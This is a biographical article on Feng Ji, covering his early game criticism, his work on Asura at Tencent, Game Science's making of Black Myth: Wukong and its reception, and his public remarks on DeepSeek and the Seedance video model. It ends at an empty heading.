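# Feng Ji: from Tencent game designer to head of Game Science and commentator on AI

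## Education, game criticism and the Tencent years, to 2014

Feng Ji (冯骥) is a Chinese video game producer and the co-founder and chief executive of the studio Game Science. He directed and produced *Black Myth: Wukong* (2024). Sixth Tone's *‘Black Myth’ and the Hunt for China’s Kojima* calls it the first AAA game from a Chinese studio, meaning one with a very large budget and team that usually sells at full price for consoles and PCs. Its success made him a national figure. The magazine 新民周刊 (2025) reported that he demonstrated the game to Premier Li Qiang. When he published an essay on AI in November 2026, games executives were sharing it within two hours, according to the commentator 介心's *冯骥的8000字长文* (2026).

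### From Wuhan to a first job in Shenzhen

Feng studied at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. The fullest account of what came next is in *Black Myth* by the games writer Yan Jinyan, 严 (2024). This sympathetic history of Game Science, published at the height of the studio's success, opens in 2004, when Feng had just graduated. He slept by day in a rented room and spent his nights in an internet café near the university, playing World of Warcraft, a massively multiplayer online game (MMO), in which thousands of players share one persistent world. When his savings ran out, he borrowed from classmates to keep playing. The usual next step was to prepare for the postgraduate entrance exams, but he doubted the point of both study and work. In 2005 he sent out more than a dozen résumés, and a small game company in Shenzhen hired him as a planner, the usual Chinese term for a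 game designer.

Accounts differ on when Feng entered the industry. Global Voices gives 2004, a round ten years before he founded his studio, but the evidence for 2005 is stronger. 严 ties 2005 to particular events, and World of Warcraft went on sale in North America only in late November 2004 and reached Chinese servers in 2005, so a long spell of nights in the café followed by a job hunt could not fit into 2004. The café scene, too, probably took place a little later than the year given for it.

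They also differ on how his studies ended. The summary at the top of GenK's Vietnamese profile, *Sự thật ít ai biết về cha đẻ Black Myth* (2026), calls him a heavy game addict who *bỏ học*, which can mean either dropping out or skipping classes. Dropping out of university is hard to reconcile with 严, who calls him a recent graduate. Feng seems to have given up preparing for postgraduate entry, not a course he had begun.

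His job in Shenzhen was to design events inside a running MMO. He had three months for the first one. After that he produced small events constantly and a big one every month. Nobody checked whether the events did any good or asked him where the game should go or what its players needed. Feng summed up the job as stopping players from getting bored. Meanwhile, the industry was arguing over Zheng Tu (征途), an MMO by the entrepreneur Shi Yuzhu. It was the best-known Chinese success of the free-to-play model, in which people pay nothing to play and the company earns money by selling items and advantages inside the game. People debated how much Shi had made and whether the methods were ethical. 严 writes that the discussion always ended with the question of whether to copy them.

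### "Who murdered our games?"

In 2007, after a little over two years of this, Feng wrote a very long article titled 谁谋杀了我们的游戏, usually translated "Who murdered our games?".

One of its subjects was the number of Chinese games that were cancelled before anyone could play them, after teams had worked on them for a year or so. Feng compared these projects to stillborn babies. *How Black Myth* (2023), an article by Valentine and Chan for the games site IGN, translates a passage in which he lists possible causes, including weak sperm, too short a pregnancy, poor nutrition and unskilled surgeons at the caesarean. These read as metaphors for the ordinary explanations for a failed project, such as a poor idea, a rushed schedule, too little money or bad execution. But Feng put much of the blame on teams who felt no excitement about the game they were making.

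Feng blamed capital for planners drifting away from players. In a passage that Global Voices printed in Chinese and English, he wrote that capital had "alienated" the original purpose of making online games. His word, 异化, is the standard Chinese translation of Marx's term for work that has become foreign to the people who do it. He argued that a company defines an online game first as a service that must keep earning, so every task has to serve continuous profit and keep users inside the game for hundreds or thousands of hours. Planners who work to those goals stop asking how to make something interesting that gives players pleasure, and start asking how to design "a successful internet trap" (互联网圈套).

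The trap Feng described in this passage was meant to capture players' time. He argued that the whole design aimed to keep people playing, because this kind of business earns its money from the people it keeps, and he did not discuss particular sales tricks. Elsewhere in the essay he complained that the industry treated players like livestock. He included himself in the criticism, writing that the online game business had produced "a bunch of bastards like me", a line that Yan quotes. His own job was to invent one event after another so that nobody would log off.

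This is one junior planner's account of the industry from one small company, and the passages in circulation contain no figures. Others reached similar conclusions independently. Six years later, Richard Bartle, a British games scholar who had co-written the first multi-user online world in the late 1970s, made several of the same complaints about MMOs in general. In *The Decline of MMOs*, Bartle (2013) argued that chasing ever more players had diluted the games, that too many of them played identically, and that players had learned to want experiences they did not actually want. In China, the Ministry of Culture (文化部) still listed the sameness of products first among the market's problems in its report for 2012, *2012 中国网络游戏市场年度报告* (2013).

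The essay's imagery later drew criticism. Valentine and Chan treat it as an early example of the crude manner of Feng's posts on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, and their article accuses Game Science of a history of sexism. Feng's fans told them his manner was the plain speech of a man who cared about games. Some developers and players, many of them women, found it off-putting and objected that the studio had never apologised. Some Chinese-language outlets disputed the article, saying that it had mistranslated posts and that the language was vulgar but not sexist.

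### Asura

After the essay, Feng moved to Tencent, an internet company then becoming China's largest games publisher. He ran publishing and operations for Xun Xian (寻仙), an MMO that Tencent had licensed from another developer and that other teams at the company had passed over. A colleague who kept pointing out the game's flaws recalled that Feng responded each time by praising its art. Feng pressed the developers for more plot and more cinematic scenes, which were not priorities in online games then.

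In about 2008, when Feng had spent eighteen months on Xun Xian, Tencent had no flagship MMO of its own and a new in-house game engine to show off. Feng pitched an MMO based on *Journey to the West*, the sixteenth-century novel about the Monkey King, and won a transfer to the project as lead planner. The game became Dou Zhan Shen (斗战神), or Asura in English. Feng was its senior designer and most visible face, while Liu Dan was its producer.

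Early versions of Asura had a cute, cartoonish look. The tone darkened after Yang Qi, an artist who would later co-found Game Science with Feng, joined the team. They tried the title "Bloodstained Journey to the West" and dropped it after harsh criticism, but kept the idea of a *Journey to the West* for adults. The project was very ambitious by the time Tencent unveiled it in December 2010, with Feng on stage beside the head of the company's games business. The team grew from fewer than 30 people to nearly 200. Players would see the action from above and fight through dungeons in small groups, much as in the American game Diablo. Each character class was to feel like a separate game. Feng wanted players to be able to transform as the Monkey King does, and the programmers had to make arrows that could miss, which was rare in an MMO. The first three chapters were full of film sequences, and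 each ended with an original music video. Yang said that one scene, in which a demon army charged and no two creatures were alike, cost 8 million yuan.

Who wrote the story is less clear than fans sometimes assume. 严 credits Jin Hezai, the author of a popular novel about the Monkey King, as the game's "world-building architect", which is a narrower credit than scriptwriter. 严 names no scriptwriter, and nothing in the history supports giving Feng sole authorship.

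Liu Dan said in an interview of the period that Asura should break with unlimited item sales, and that the fun of a game should come from the game rather than from what people paid. Zhao Wenyong, a programmer on Asura and later Game Science's technical director, recalled years afterwards that the project had performance targets, but that they were probably among the least pressing at Tencent because senior managers mainly wanted the game for the company's reputation. If he is right, revenue targets had little influence on the original design.

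The early results were excellent. In the first round of testing, in 2011, 99.7% of invited players activated their accounts, more than 85% were highly satisfied, and nearly half logged in almost every day during the first month. At the open beta in 2013, when anyone could join, more than 600,000 people were online at once, but the metrics then fell sharply. 严 gives no source for these numbers, and figures like these normally come from the publisher.

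Part of the trouble was that the team wanted to make a different kind of game from the one Tencent had to run. A free-to-play MMO makes its money from people who play for months. Asura's best material was its story, and players got through it far faster than the team could produce more. The first three chapters had taken over three years to make. The four-player dungeons also did little to create the lasting ties between players that hold an MMO together. So the designers linked the dungeons to player sects (the game's version of guilds) and had the sects compete for resources in the open world, but many players disliked the social pressure. The music videos stopped after the chapter about Lady White Bone, a demon from the novel, and voice acting dwindled. Players expected new chapters but got filler systems, and they coined a bitter saying, "After Lady White Bone, there is no more Journey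 to the West." The team released five of the eight planned chapters, and team members said religious censorship also held back some of the story.

The fans whom Valentine and Chan describe were certain that Tencent's push for microtransactions, small purchases inside the game, had derailed Asura, and one said that it had turned it into a "trash game". Mai Ke, who teaches organisational behaviour at a Shanghai business school, took a similar view in a commentary on Black Myth, *《黑神话:悟空》,靠什么让中外玩家争当“天命人”?* (麦, 2024). Mai argued that investors' pressure for quick returns had pulled the product away from its makers' intentions and left players with repetitive daily tasks, compulsory social play and an ordinary pay-heavy game. Zhao, who was there, recalled that Asura first lost its favoured place at Tencent because of a disastrous run of updates to the fifth chapter, and that the increase in microtransactions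 followed naturally.

These judgements were all made in hindsight, but Zhao's order of events fits the dates better. Asura's numbers dropped soon after the 2013 launch, and Yan places the heavier selling around the Lunar New Year of 2014. Tencent seems to have pushed players to spend more because the game was already losing them, and this probably drove more of them away. The need to keep people logged in came much earlier and had already changed the design before the pressure to spend increased.

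The market also changed while the team was building Asura. China's Ministry of Culture put the country's online game market at 60.1 billion yuan in 2012, up 28%, but the number of mobile players had risen by 63% in a year and revenue from browser games by 87%. The ministry expected games installed on a PC, like Asura, to go through a gradual transition. Liu Dan conceded at an industry event that PC games were a sunset business. Developers at a neighbouring Tencent studio were making a mobile game that earned huge sums with the help of the messaging app WeChat. Tencent also announced browser and mobile spin-offs of Asura.

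The videos the team made for company parties show its mood. In one, for their studio's 2013 annual meeting, staff sang that five years of effort could not match a single day of Blade & Soul, a rival Korean MMO. Valentine and Chan describe another, from a 2014 meeting, that imagined the staff's lives after the game closed. It portrayed a few of the men as adult-film actors and one as a rapist, and some of the women as nightclub hostesses and foot-bath attendants. Some of the video's makers later co-founded Game Science, but Valentine and Chan do not name them. Tencent declined to comment.

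In early 2014 Feng often answered complaints in the player forums about prices, class balance, drop rates, bots and endless grinding. These were common complaints about MMOs, and some were similar to what he had written himself in 2007. That April Tencent released a series of comic videos in which the designers faced their critics. In the best-known one, angry players slap Feng and hit him with ramen bowls.

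Two months later he left with Yang and five other core members of the team to found Game Science. Feng later told IGN China that his main reason for leaving was the boom in mobile games. Valentine and Chan's account, in which he leaves a year after the change in monetisation, can give the impression that he left over microtransactions, in keeping with his 2007 essay. Feng had decided on a mobile game before the studio existed. Yang thought phone screens were too small for the kind of game he cared about, but Feng persuaded him that they needed a quick hit to survive.

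## Game Science: from mobile games to Black Myth: Wukong

### Two mobile games

Seven people founded Game Science on 13 June 2014. They had spent years on an online PC game, and most of the early team knew little about designing for phones. The only mobile game that had captivated Feng was Dao Ta Chuan Qi (刀塔传奇), by Wang Xinwen, a former Tencent colleague who had left to start his own studio. In this type of game, players collect heroes, who fight mostly on their own, and tap the screen to trigger their special moves. The new studio set out to make something similar. 严 describes the team taking Wang's game apart to see how it worked. Jiang Baicun, an Asura designer who joined after a call from Feng, spent thousands of yuan in the game to understand its appeal, and the team had a prototype within a week.

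NetEase, Tencent's largest Chinese rival, published the game in 2015 as Bai Jiang Xing (百将行), or 100 Heroes. Its characters were loosely based on those in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the classic novel about the wars at the end of the Han dynasty. Guan Yu, a general known for his loyalty, became a dragon, and the heavily armoured Cao Ren became a robot built like a fortress. The art won some admirers, but the game had the same limits as its model. It attracted 500,000 players in its first month, then retention fell sharply, and the total after a year was barely 800,000. Two years later Feng said it had carried the "original sin" of being a copycat. The game still earned enough to keep the studio going.

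Yang then proposed a console-quality single-player game, but the partners shelved the idea as too expensive and risky for a two-year-old company. They did decide at a review meeting to stop catering to the market and make games they themselves loved.

The next game, Art of War: Red Tides (战争艺术：赤潮), grew out of Desert Storm, a fan-made map for the strategy game StarCraft II. Feng had been playing the map for a long time, and in 2016 he travelled to Wuhan with several sheets of questions and talked to its creator for hours. Red Tides simplified the idea for phones. Players had 12 seconds each turn to plan, then used commander skills during the battle, and a match lasted about ten minutes. The units were varied and complicated, and the benefit of a good decision often came only much later, as in chess.

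An early version on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, drew about 400,000 users without marketing, and 87% of its reviews were positive. When the iPhone version came out in 2017, Apple recommended it on the App Store in 154 countries and regions, and it reached third among free games, behind two Tencent titles. Shine's *How China's first AAA game came to be* calls it the studio's first truly successful product. A subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, acquired the game in 2019. It is unclear how much of the later budget came from the two mobile games.

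### The 2018 decision

According to Shine, the team wanted to make single-player games from the start and made phone games first because they were the quickest way to raise the money. Yang did want this, but Feng was less consistent. After Red Tides, Yang again proposed a single-player game to Feng. Yang believed that a person has only about ten peak creative years and that one big game could use up five of them. Feng persuaded him to make another mobile game instead, one that would combine role-playing with strategy and make money quickly.

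On the evening of 25 February 2018, Feng called the partners to an unplanned meeting, where they agreed to keep the mobile team and assign a few people to a single-player action game. Feng has given several reasons for changing his mind. Yang, a co-founder, had told him over dinner that there would always be an excuse not to start, and that he was finding the company less appealing. This sounded like a warning that Yang might leave. Feng had also grown restless while preparing the next mobile project.

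The size of the Chinese market was a further argument for making the game. While preparing figures for the studio's 2017 annual meeting, the operations director, Lan Weiyi, and his colleagues noticed that Steam now had more users in China than in the United States. They compared the position of single-player games to that of Chinese film in 2002, just before Zhang Yimou's *Hero* began the era of domestic blockbusters. The number of users was weak evidence that people would pay full price for a Chinese game, and nobody had yet tried to sell one at this scale. But the studio reckoned that sales of 3 to 5 million copies would be enough to keep it viable. At the game's eventual Chinese price of 268 yuan, 3 million copies would bring in about 800 million yuan before the shops took their share.

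Yang joked that the company had gone from 99 possible pitfalls to 100. Keeping the mobile team limited the danger at first. The studio later scrapped a mobile project that had done well in trials so it could put as many people as possible on Black Myth: Wukong.

Game Science chose to make an action role-playing game because a staff survey found that these were the games its employees had played longest on Steam. Feng reasoned that developers understand players better when they are players themselves. In 2007 he had complained that planners had lost touch with players. Yang wanted to set the story in China's warlord era of the early twentieth century, but the partners settled on *Journey to the West*, the material they had left unfinished at Tencent.

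### Making the game

Seven or eight people began by building a level set on Flower-Fruit Mountain, the Monkey King's home, with a battle against celestial soldiers in the clouds. They had to learn Unreal Engine 4, the Epic Games software they used to build the game, from its documentation. By the end of 2018 the level was only partly finished, and Yang did not think he had enough experience to match God of War, a Sony series that was one of the team's benchmarks. The team moved from Shenzhen to Hangzhou that December for a slower pace and lower living costs. In 2019, with 20 people, it set the unfinished level aside and built a simpler one, Black Wind Mountain, to the standard it wanted for the whole game.

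On the mobile games, Yang had asked for two characters a week. On Black Myth: Wukong he could ask for only one every two months, and the game needed more than 160. If that was one artist's pace, the characters alone amounted to nearly 27 years of work. Outside contractors made many of the models, and a model of a large building could cost over 100,000 yuan. The team built its own motion-capture system for a little over 10,000 yuan, using a second-hand cable, a lens bought online and parts of a virtual-reality headset. A professional system would have cost hundreds of thousands.

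The studio also needed more people than its founders knew personally, so it released a trailer on 20 August 2020 to recruit them. Feng edited all 13 minutes himself, wrote the dialogue and showed the staff a new cut every two weeks from April. Yang bet on 3 million views, while Feng thought 500,000 would be good. New Lines Magazine's *Video Games Are China's Next Soft Power Grab* reports that within a day the trailer had more than 10 million views on the Chinese video site Bilibili and another 2 million on YouTube. More than 10,000 people applied for jobs. The studio had about 30 people on the project at the time and kept to its plan of hiring 10 to 15 of the applicants for the time being. It had nearly 90 people by mid-2021, and the finished game's credits list a team of 140.

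That same afternoon Feng called a company meeting, praised the trailer and then showed the staff dozens of negative comments about it. Some of the doubts were fair. Xinmin Weekly (2020) described the graphics and systems as close to AAA standard but noted that experienced players did not find the design especially original and that some monsters looked half Chinese and half Western.

In 2021 the team moved to Unreal Engine 5. Zhao Wenyong, the technical director, told Jimmy Thang, an interviewer for Epic's own site, that the change went faster than an earlier update within version 4, which had taken more than a month. Zhao singled out two features of version 5. Nanite displays very detailed models without the usual work of making simplified copies, and Lumen calculates in real time how light bounces around a scene, which developers otherwise have to compute in advance or fake with extra lights.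 Epic had an obvious interest in publishing this praise, but both features suited a small team with a huge number of carved surfaces to show.

Many of the surfaces in Black Myth: Wukong come from real temples and statues. Over four years the developers travelled across China and made three-dimensional scans of them with the help of local cultural institutions. A tower in the Black Wind Mountain chapter is modelled on the twin pagodas of the Kaiyuan Temple in Quanzhou, and other scenes draw on the Dazu Rock Carvings. The scans produced far more material than the game could use. In 2024 Game Science agreed with the carmaker BYD to continue digitising monuments, partly to help with future restoration.

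After the 2020 trailer, the studio gave players an update every 20 August. The newspaper article *西游IP游戏，敢问路在何方* (2024) lists a second gameplay video in 2021, a dialogue scene with a spider demon in 2022 and a public trial in Hangzhou in 2023. In February 2024, the game received the government licence it needed to be sold in China.

### Investors

The studio's main early backer was Hero Games, a Chinese publisher. Wang Xinwen, whose game Feng had copied, recommended him to Hero Games' chief executive, Daniel Wu. Wu did not understand Red Tides when he first saw it, but went on to play it for more than 300 hours. Hero Games bought 19% of Game Science in 2017. According to Game World Observer's *Tencent has acquired another part of the studio behind Black Myth* (2026), Wu told Bloomberg that the shares cost 60 million yuan, which would value the whole studio at about 316 million yuan.

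Tencent later took a stake in Game Science. Liu (2021), in *Tencent Lifts Stake in Indie Studio Game Science to Draw Closer*, cited an unnamed insider who put the stake at 5%, the smallest of any shareholder. The insider said Tencent had promised not to interfere in decisions and mainly wanted to help its former employees. Game Science hoped for technical support in return, since Tencent also owned part of Epic. Feng said he held no grudge against his former employer.

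Tencent's stake in Game Science grew from 5% to 24% when it took over Hero Games' shares, which made it the only outside shareholder, according to Game World Observer. Insiders hold the remaining 76%. The site dates the purchase to 1 May 2026, when the change appeared in a Chinese company database, and raises the possibility that Tencent paid billions of yuan, which seems unlikely. The South China Morning Post had reported in August 2024 that Hero Games sold its shares in 2022 and was still waiting for part of the payment. If so, the parties made the deal two years before anyone knew how the game would sell, and the change was recorded only in 2026.

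Estimates of the game's cost also differ. 新民周刊, citing the Hangzhou tax office, gives a total of more than 300 million yuan (about $42 million), while Bloomberg put the budget at $70 million. The tax office's figure came from a discussion of tax relief and covers only the research and development that Game Science paid for directly, so Bloomberg's is probably closer to the full cost.

### Release and reception

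Black Myth: Wukong came out on PC and PlayStation 5 on 20 August 2024. The player controls the Destined One, a monkey with a staff who travels through six chapters to recover relics that might revive Sun Wukong, the Monkey King. The game is mostly hard fights against demons, and defeating some of them lets the player take their shape. Each chapter ends with an animated film. Asura had promised transformations and dropped its chapter-ending videos halfway, so Wukong gave Feng's team a second try at both. Under the new business model, people paid once, so the studio had no reason to keep them logged in for months. Feng told the state broadcaster CCTV that developers should be able to recommend a game to their own children without worry.

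In China, the launch was the top subject on Weibo all day. Fortune (2024) reports that the coffee chain Luckin, which was giving away posters of the game with one of its drinks, ran out and had to apologise. More than 2.2 million people were playing at once on Steam that day, and over 2.4 million two days later. No single-player game had ever had that many simultaneous players on Steam. Including consoles and other PC stores, the peak was 3 million.

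| Period | Copies sold | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First day | over 4.5 million | 麦 |
| First three days | over 10 million | Game Science |
| First two weeks | 18 million | Daniel Wu of Hero Games |
| First month | 20 million | Ken Kutaragi, former head of PlayStation, and Epic |
| To 10 December 2024 | 22.4 million on Steam alone | VG Insights, a data firm, in 新民周刊 |
| First year | over 27 million | Analysts, in Game World Observer |
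| To June 2026 | 30 million | A Communist Youth League report |

Only the 10 million figure is official. When the games site Eurogamer asked about the Youth League's number in 2026, Game Science said it had nothing to add to its announcement from the game's first days. The other figures come from partners and outside estimates, but their growth over time is plausible. A briefing from China's culture ministry put first-day revenue above 1.5 billion yuan, or roughly 330 yuan a copy, which is plausible if many buyers paid the higher foreign price or chose the deluxe edition. VG Insights estimated revenue of over $1.1 billion by December. Studio staff have said about half the sales came from outside China.

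Players liked the game more than critics did. In the first week or so, more than 95% of about 520,000 Steam reviews were positive, 麦 reported, and the share was above 97% in Chinese, Italian, Thai and Spanish. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gives the game 81 out of 100 on PC and 76 on PlayStation 5. The two measures are not directly comparable, because Steam only asks buyers whether they recommend a game. Windows Central's reviewer praised the boss fights but found the stretches between them weaker, and The Escapist's reviewer argued that the game missed what makes others of its kind enticing. The game also shipped without a map. A free update added one in December, after what 新民周刊 describes as a long wait by players. Two days later, the game won best action game and the public vote at The Game Awards, but not game of the year.

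Black Myth: Wukong did not reach Microsoft's Xbox until August 2025. Feng blamed the difficulty of fitting the game into the 10 GB of shared memory in the cheaper Xbox model. An anonymous source told IGN that the cause was an exclusivity deal with Sony, but the games journalist Jeff Grubb heard from his own contacts that no such deal existed.

### Sexism and the streamer guidelines

The success of the 2020 trailer also drew attention to what Feng and his colleagues had posted online. Zhang writes in *Why Black Myth*, an opinion column for the South China Morning Post, that Feng made sexually explicit comments soon after the trailer appeared, which led some people to boycott the game. AP's *A blockbuster Chinese video game sparks debate on sexism* describes a post that critics attributed to him, which used oral sex as a metaphor for the praise the trailer was getting. AP could not verify the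 screenshots, though players it interviewed remembered seeing the posts. 严 says that Feng later limited his Weibo page to six months of posts to manage players' expectations, which makes older posts harder to check.

Valentine and Chan's investigation for IGN in November 2023 presented such posts alongside the studio's recruitment material, including a 2015 poster of a man holding a can of Red Bull over his genitals. They also cited a Weibo post in which Yang attributed separate games for men and women to "biological conditions". Justin Carter noted in Game Developer that IGN had examined public statements and that behaviour inside the studio remained unverified. One woman on Weibo wrote that she had wanted to buy the game but would now stick to foreign ones. When the game came out, a collection of the screenshots received more than 400,000 likes.

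Game Science did not answer AP's questions and has not apologised publicly. Dino Ying, the chairman of Hero Games, said only that the studio tried not to get into distractions. According to Zhang, the studio's defenders argue that such criticism deliberately stirs up hostility between the sexes. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 objected that nobody could check what IGN's anonymous critics said. Feng Xu, the secretary of a games industry association in Chengdu, told AP that players care only whether a game is good and fun. Chinese outlets complained that IGN mistranslated the posts, and some of them may be milder than IGN made them seem. That complaint does not apply to the posters, which were pictures that the company published under its own name.

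A second dispute began days before the launch, when Benoît Reinier, a French video maker and former games journalist, published a document that had come with his offer of an early copy. It told recipients to avoid politics, "feminist propaganda", Covid-19 and China's policies on the games industry, along with more ordinary things such as insults and nudity. Kotaku relayed a report that the sender worked for Hero Games, the co-publisher. *"Black Myth Wukong": "Feminist propaganda" and criticism of China banned*, from heise online, noted that Forbes and the games outlet GLHF had confirmed the document as authentic, and that it seemed to have gone only to streamers and other content creators, not to journalists. Reinier declined to show the game.

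Aftermath called the restrictions extreme but not far from what content creators sometimes face when companies give them early copies. The list was not a binding secrecy agreement. It may have backfired, because it put the word "feminist" into headlines around the world in launch week. The reporting traces the list to Hero Games' marketing staff and does not show that Feng wrote or approved it.

### Black Myth: Zhong Kui

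After the release the studio worked on an expansion for Wukong, but Feng was in a haze. He had imagined the game for nearly twenty years, and it had gone far better than he expected. In 2025 he suggested to Yang and the others that they make a new game instead. They announced Black Myth: Zhong Kui on 20 August 2025, Chinese time, at the Gamescom fair in Germany. Zhong Kui is a ghost hunter from Chinese folklore.

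The studio described the project as little more than an empty folder, and the trailer was a short computer-animated film with no gameplay footage. Yang said the film had taken almost half a year to make. He had not remembered Zhong Kui riding a tiger, but then found that Ming dynasty paintings often show him on one. Guiyang Evening News (2025) quotes the studio's explanation that the Destined One's story had reached a pause and the team wanted to try a different kind of gameplay, world and storytelling. The studio also promised to reflect hard on the earlier game's shortcomings, and said elsewhere that the Monkey King's story would return.

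A year later, on 20 August 2026, Game Science released 15 minutes of gameplay and story from an unfinished build. The game was nominated for most wanted title at the Golden Joystick Awards that November but did not win. The studio plans to release it on PC and consoles but has not given a date.

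## How a game producer became a public commentator on AI

Before November 2026, Feng's known statements on AI were few and short, and all concerned generative AI, which produces text, images, video or code. Chinese sources often call its output AIGC, for "AI-generated content".

### Ninety points out of a hundred

Feng made the earliest of these statements in September 2024, a month after Black Myth: Wukong came out, at a Beijing Culture Forum event on traditional culture held at Tencent's Beijing offices. The Global Times published his remarks on 24 September in *《黑神话:悟空》制作人冯骥:游戏+非遗打动海外玩家* (2024).

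Feng said AI tools could now produce polished work with one click, which made much design work cheaper and faster and evened out people's abilities. But he thought anything a program could generate would be fairly mediocre in personality and feeling. If everyone had reached 90 points, a developer who wanted to stand out had to aim for 95 by working more slowly and finding the parts of a game that technology could not replace. His example was Nintendo, which kept to a principle it calls "lateral thinking with withered technology", or finding new uses for old, cheap components, while Western studios chased better graphics and more lifelike sound. Nintendo was still one of the most valuable games companies in the world.

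The argument is that work anyone can produce at the press of a button gives nobody a competitive advantage, so value moves to whatever is still scarce. The advice holds only while the tools stay near 90. If they reach 95, developers have to aim for 98, and eventually they can't do better than the tools. Feng could also afford to follow his own advice, because Game Science had just sold millions of full-price copies of a game it spent six years making. A studio with little money in reserve would struggle to pay for the work of getting from 90 to 95.

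### DeepSeek and the nation's fortunes

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a young AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, a language model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. Feng wrote about it on Weibo on 26 January. He listed six qualities, any one of which he would have considered a remarkable breakthrough, and said DeepSeek had achieved all of them at once:

- It was powerful, with reasoning comparable to that of o1, a model from the American company OpenAI.
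- It was far cheaper to train and to use.
- It was open, so anyone could download and run it, and DeepSeek had published a paper on its training.
- DeepSeek's own service was free.
- It could search the web, which o1 could not yet do.
- It was Chinese.

Users could check most of these themselves, and the claim about price was, if anything, cautious. DeepSeek charged developers 16 yuan per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes). The newspaper article *DeepSeek霸屏 谁是“大赢家”？* (2025) put its prices at about one-thirtieth of o1's. The day after Feng's post, DeepSeek's app ranked first among free apps in Apple's Chinese and American stores.

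Feng's conclusion went further than his list. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* translates it as "DeepSeek may be a technology achievement that can change a nation's fortune." The Chinese word for a nation's fortune or destiny is *guoyun* (国运). It comes from an old cosmology that tied the fate of the state to the heavens and the cycle of dynasties. Officials also use it today. Xi Jinping, for example, told scientists in 2018 that reform bears on *guoyun*. Some English accounts omit Feng's "may be" and present his claim as a certainty.

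One serious argument for linking a cheap chatbot to China's fortunes concerns compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, Wu (2025), who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, praised DeepSeek for much the same low cost and openness as Feng did, and argued that its low-cost methods broke a blockade on high-end compute. Wu calls part of the approach making up for hardware with software. If clever engineering can replace some of the missing chips, the restrictions hurt China less. But R1 did not remove the need for chips, and one strong model could not show how many of them engineering could replace.

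The phrase spread quickly. In *DeepSeek and Destiny*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the freelance writer Afra traces the "national destiny" story about DeepSeek to Feng's post. Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, then put DeepSeek in a Chinese "AI Avengers Team" against American dominance, and headline writers asked whether DeepSeek could really change the nation's destiny. The timing helped the phrase spread. Feng posted on a Sunday, and the next day DeepSeek's success set off a sharp fall in technology shares worldwide, which must have made his phrase look prophetic. The Lunar New Year holiday began that week, and the animated film *Nezha 2* was soon breaking box-office records. Afra reads the enthusiasm as partly a search for reassurance after the pandemic. A reader living in China commented under the article that there was little sign of this optimism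 outside technology circles.

Feng's language was grand, but so was some of the praise from abroad. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that the American investor had compared R1 to the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite.

On New Year's Eve, two days after Feng's post, a reply in the name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spread online. According to the reply, DeepSeek had only stood on the shoulders of giants and added a few screws, and the real national destiny lay in "a group of stubborn fools" building with code. Many people shared it as authentic, but Afra calls it a fake and says Liang stayed silent. That fits Liang's habits, since the Reuters story *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* counted only two media interviews, both with the same Chinese outlet.

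The expression was still in use a year later. In January 2026, 新民周刊 reported that an annual language survey had picked DeepSeek as China's domestic word of 2025, and quoted people in the industry who thought DeepSeek's "national destiny-level" influence was still underestimated. The magazine's supporting evidence included a Boston Consulting Group projection that financial firms could cut operating costs by 35% if they fully adopted DeepSeek's technology.

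### Seedance and the end of a childhood

Feng's next widely quoted post, on 9 February 2026, was about Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance video generator that had entered open testing two days earlier. He called it the strongest video generation model available and wrote that the childhood of AI-generated content was over. He said he was deeply shaken and a little lost.

He then asked what the world would be like if AI raised content production from a Type I to a Type II civilisation, making it 10 billion times stronger rather than 100 times. That November, ITHome's *《黑神话：悟空》制作人冯骥：AI正在改写一条数百年未变的硬边界，智力首次脱离肉身变资本要素* (2026) recalled the question. The terms come from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses the energy available on its planet, and a Type II civilisation uses the output of its star. In Carl Sagan's later version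 of the scale, each step multiplies the energy by 10 billion, which is probably where Feng got his number.

The number is unrealistic as a measure of what Seedance could do that week. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* interviewed a professional maker of AI videos, identified only as Tang, who said that a one-minute video now took about half a day instead of three or four days, which is six to eight times faster. An earlier Chinese text on AI-generated content, translated by the American think tank CSIS, predicted that the technology would narrow the gap between how much digital content people wanted and how much the industry could supply. Feng's question makes more sense as a thought experiment about what happens when there is far more content than an audience could watch.

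He also predicted "inflation" in content, meaning that, as with money, the more video there is, the less each piece is worth. The market for AI-made short dramas soon fitted this prediction. By September 2026, TMTPost's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* described that market as having peaked, with fierce competition, little profit and price cuts for Seedance itself. But a crowded market in one cheap genre is weak evidence about expensive films or games. The makers of the martial arts film *Blades of the Guardians* used Seedance in February 2026, but only for the end credits, according to TechNode's *Blades of Guardians uses Seedance 2.0 to assist in end-credit Easter egg* (2026). The director, Yuen Woo-ping, gave his account of this to Doubao, ByteDance's own AI brand.

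Feng's verdict on the model itself, which he reached within two days of the start of open testing, has held up well. The newsletter article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* called Seedance 2.0 state of the art and noted that OpenAI was preparing to shut down Sora, its rival video product. In July, TMTPost's *可灵成不了Seedance* described how Seedance had overturned the position of Kling, a Chinese competitor that had earned over 1 billion yuan the year before. By September, Seedance had led the rankings for half a year.

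Much of the alarm about forged video that week came from Pan Tianhong, a popular video maker known as Tim. On the day of Feng's post, Pan showed that Seedance could recreate his voice, his office and the back view of his body from a single photo, and called the result "terrifying". ByteDance responded by blocking uploads of celebrities' faces and requiring users to verify their identity before generating videos of themselves. The agent of the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow publicly asked whether AI-made fight scenes with Chow's likeness were an infringement. Viewers' loss of trust in realistic video is a different harm from the oversupply Feng asked about, and it happens long before output has grown ten billion times.

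### Liang's remarks and Zhong Kui

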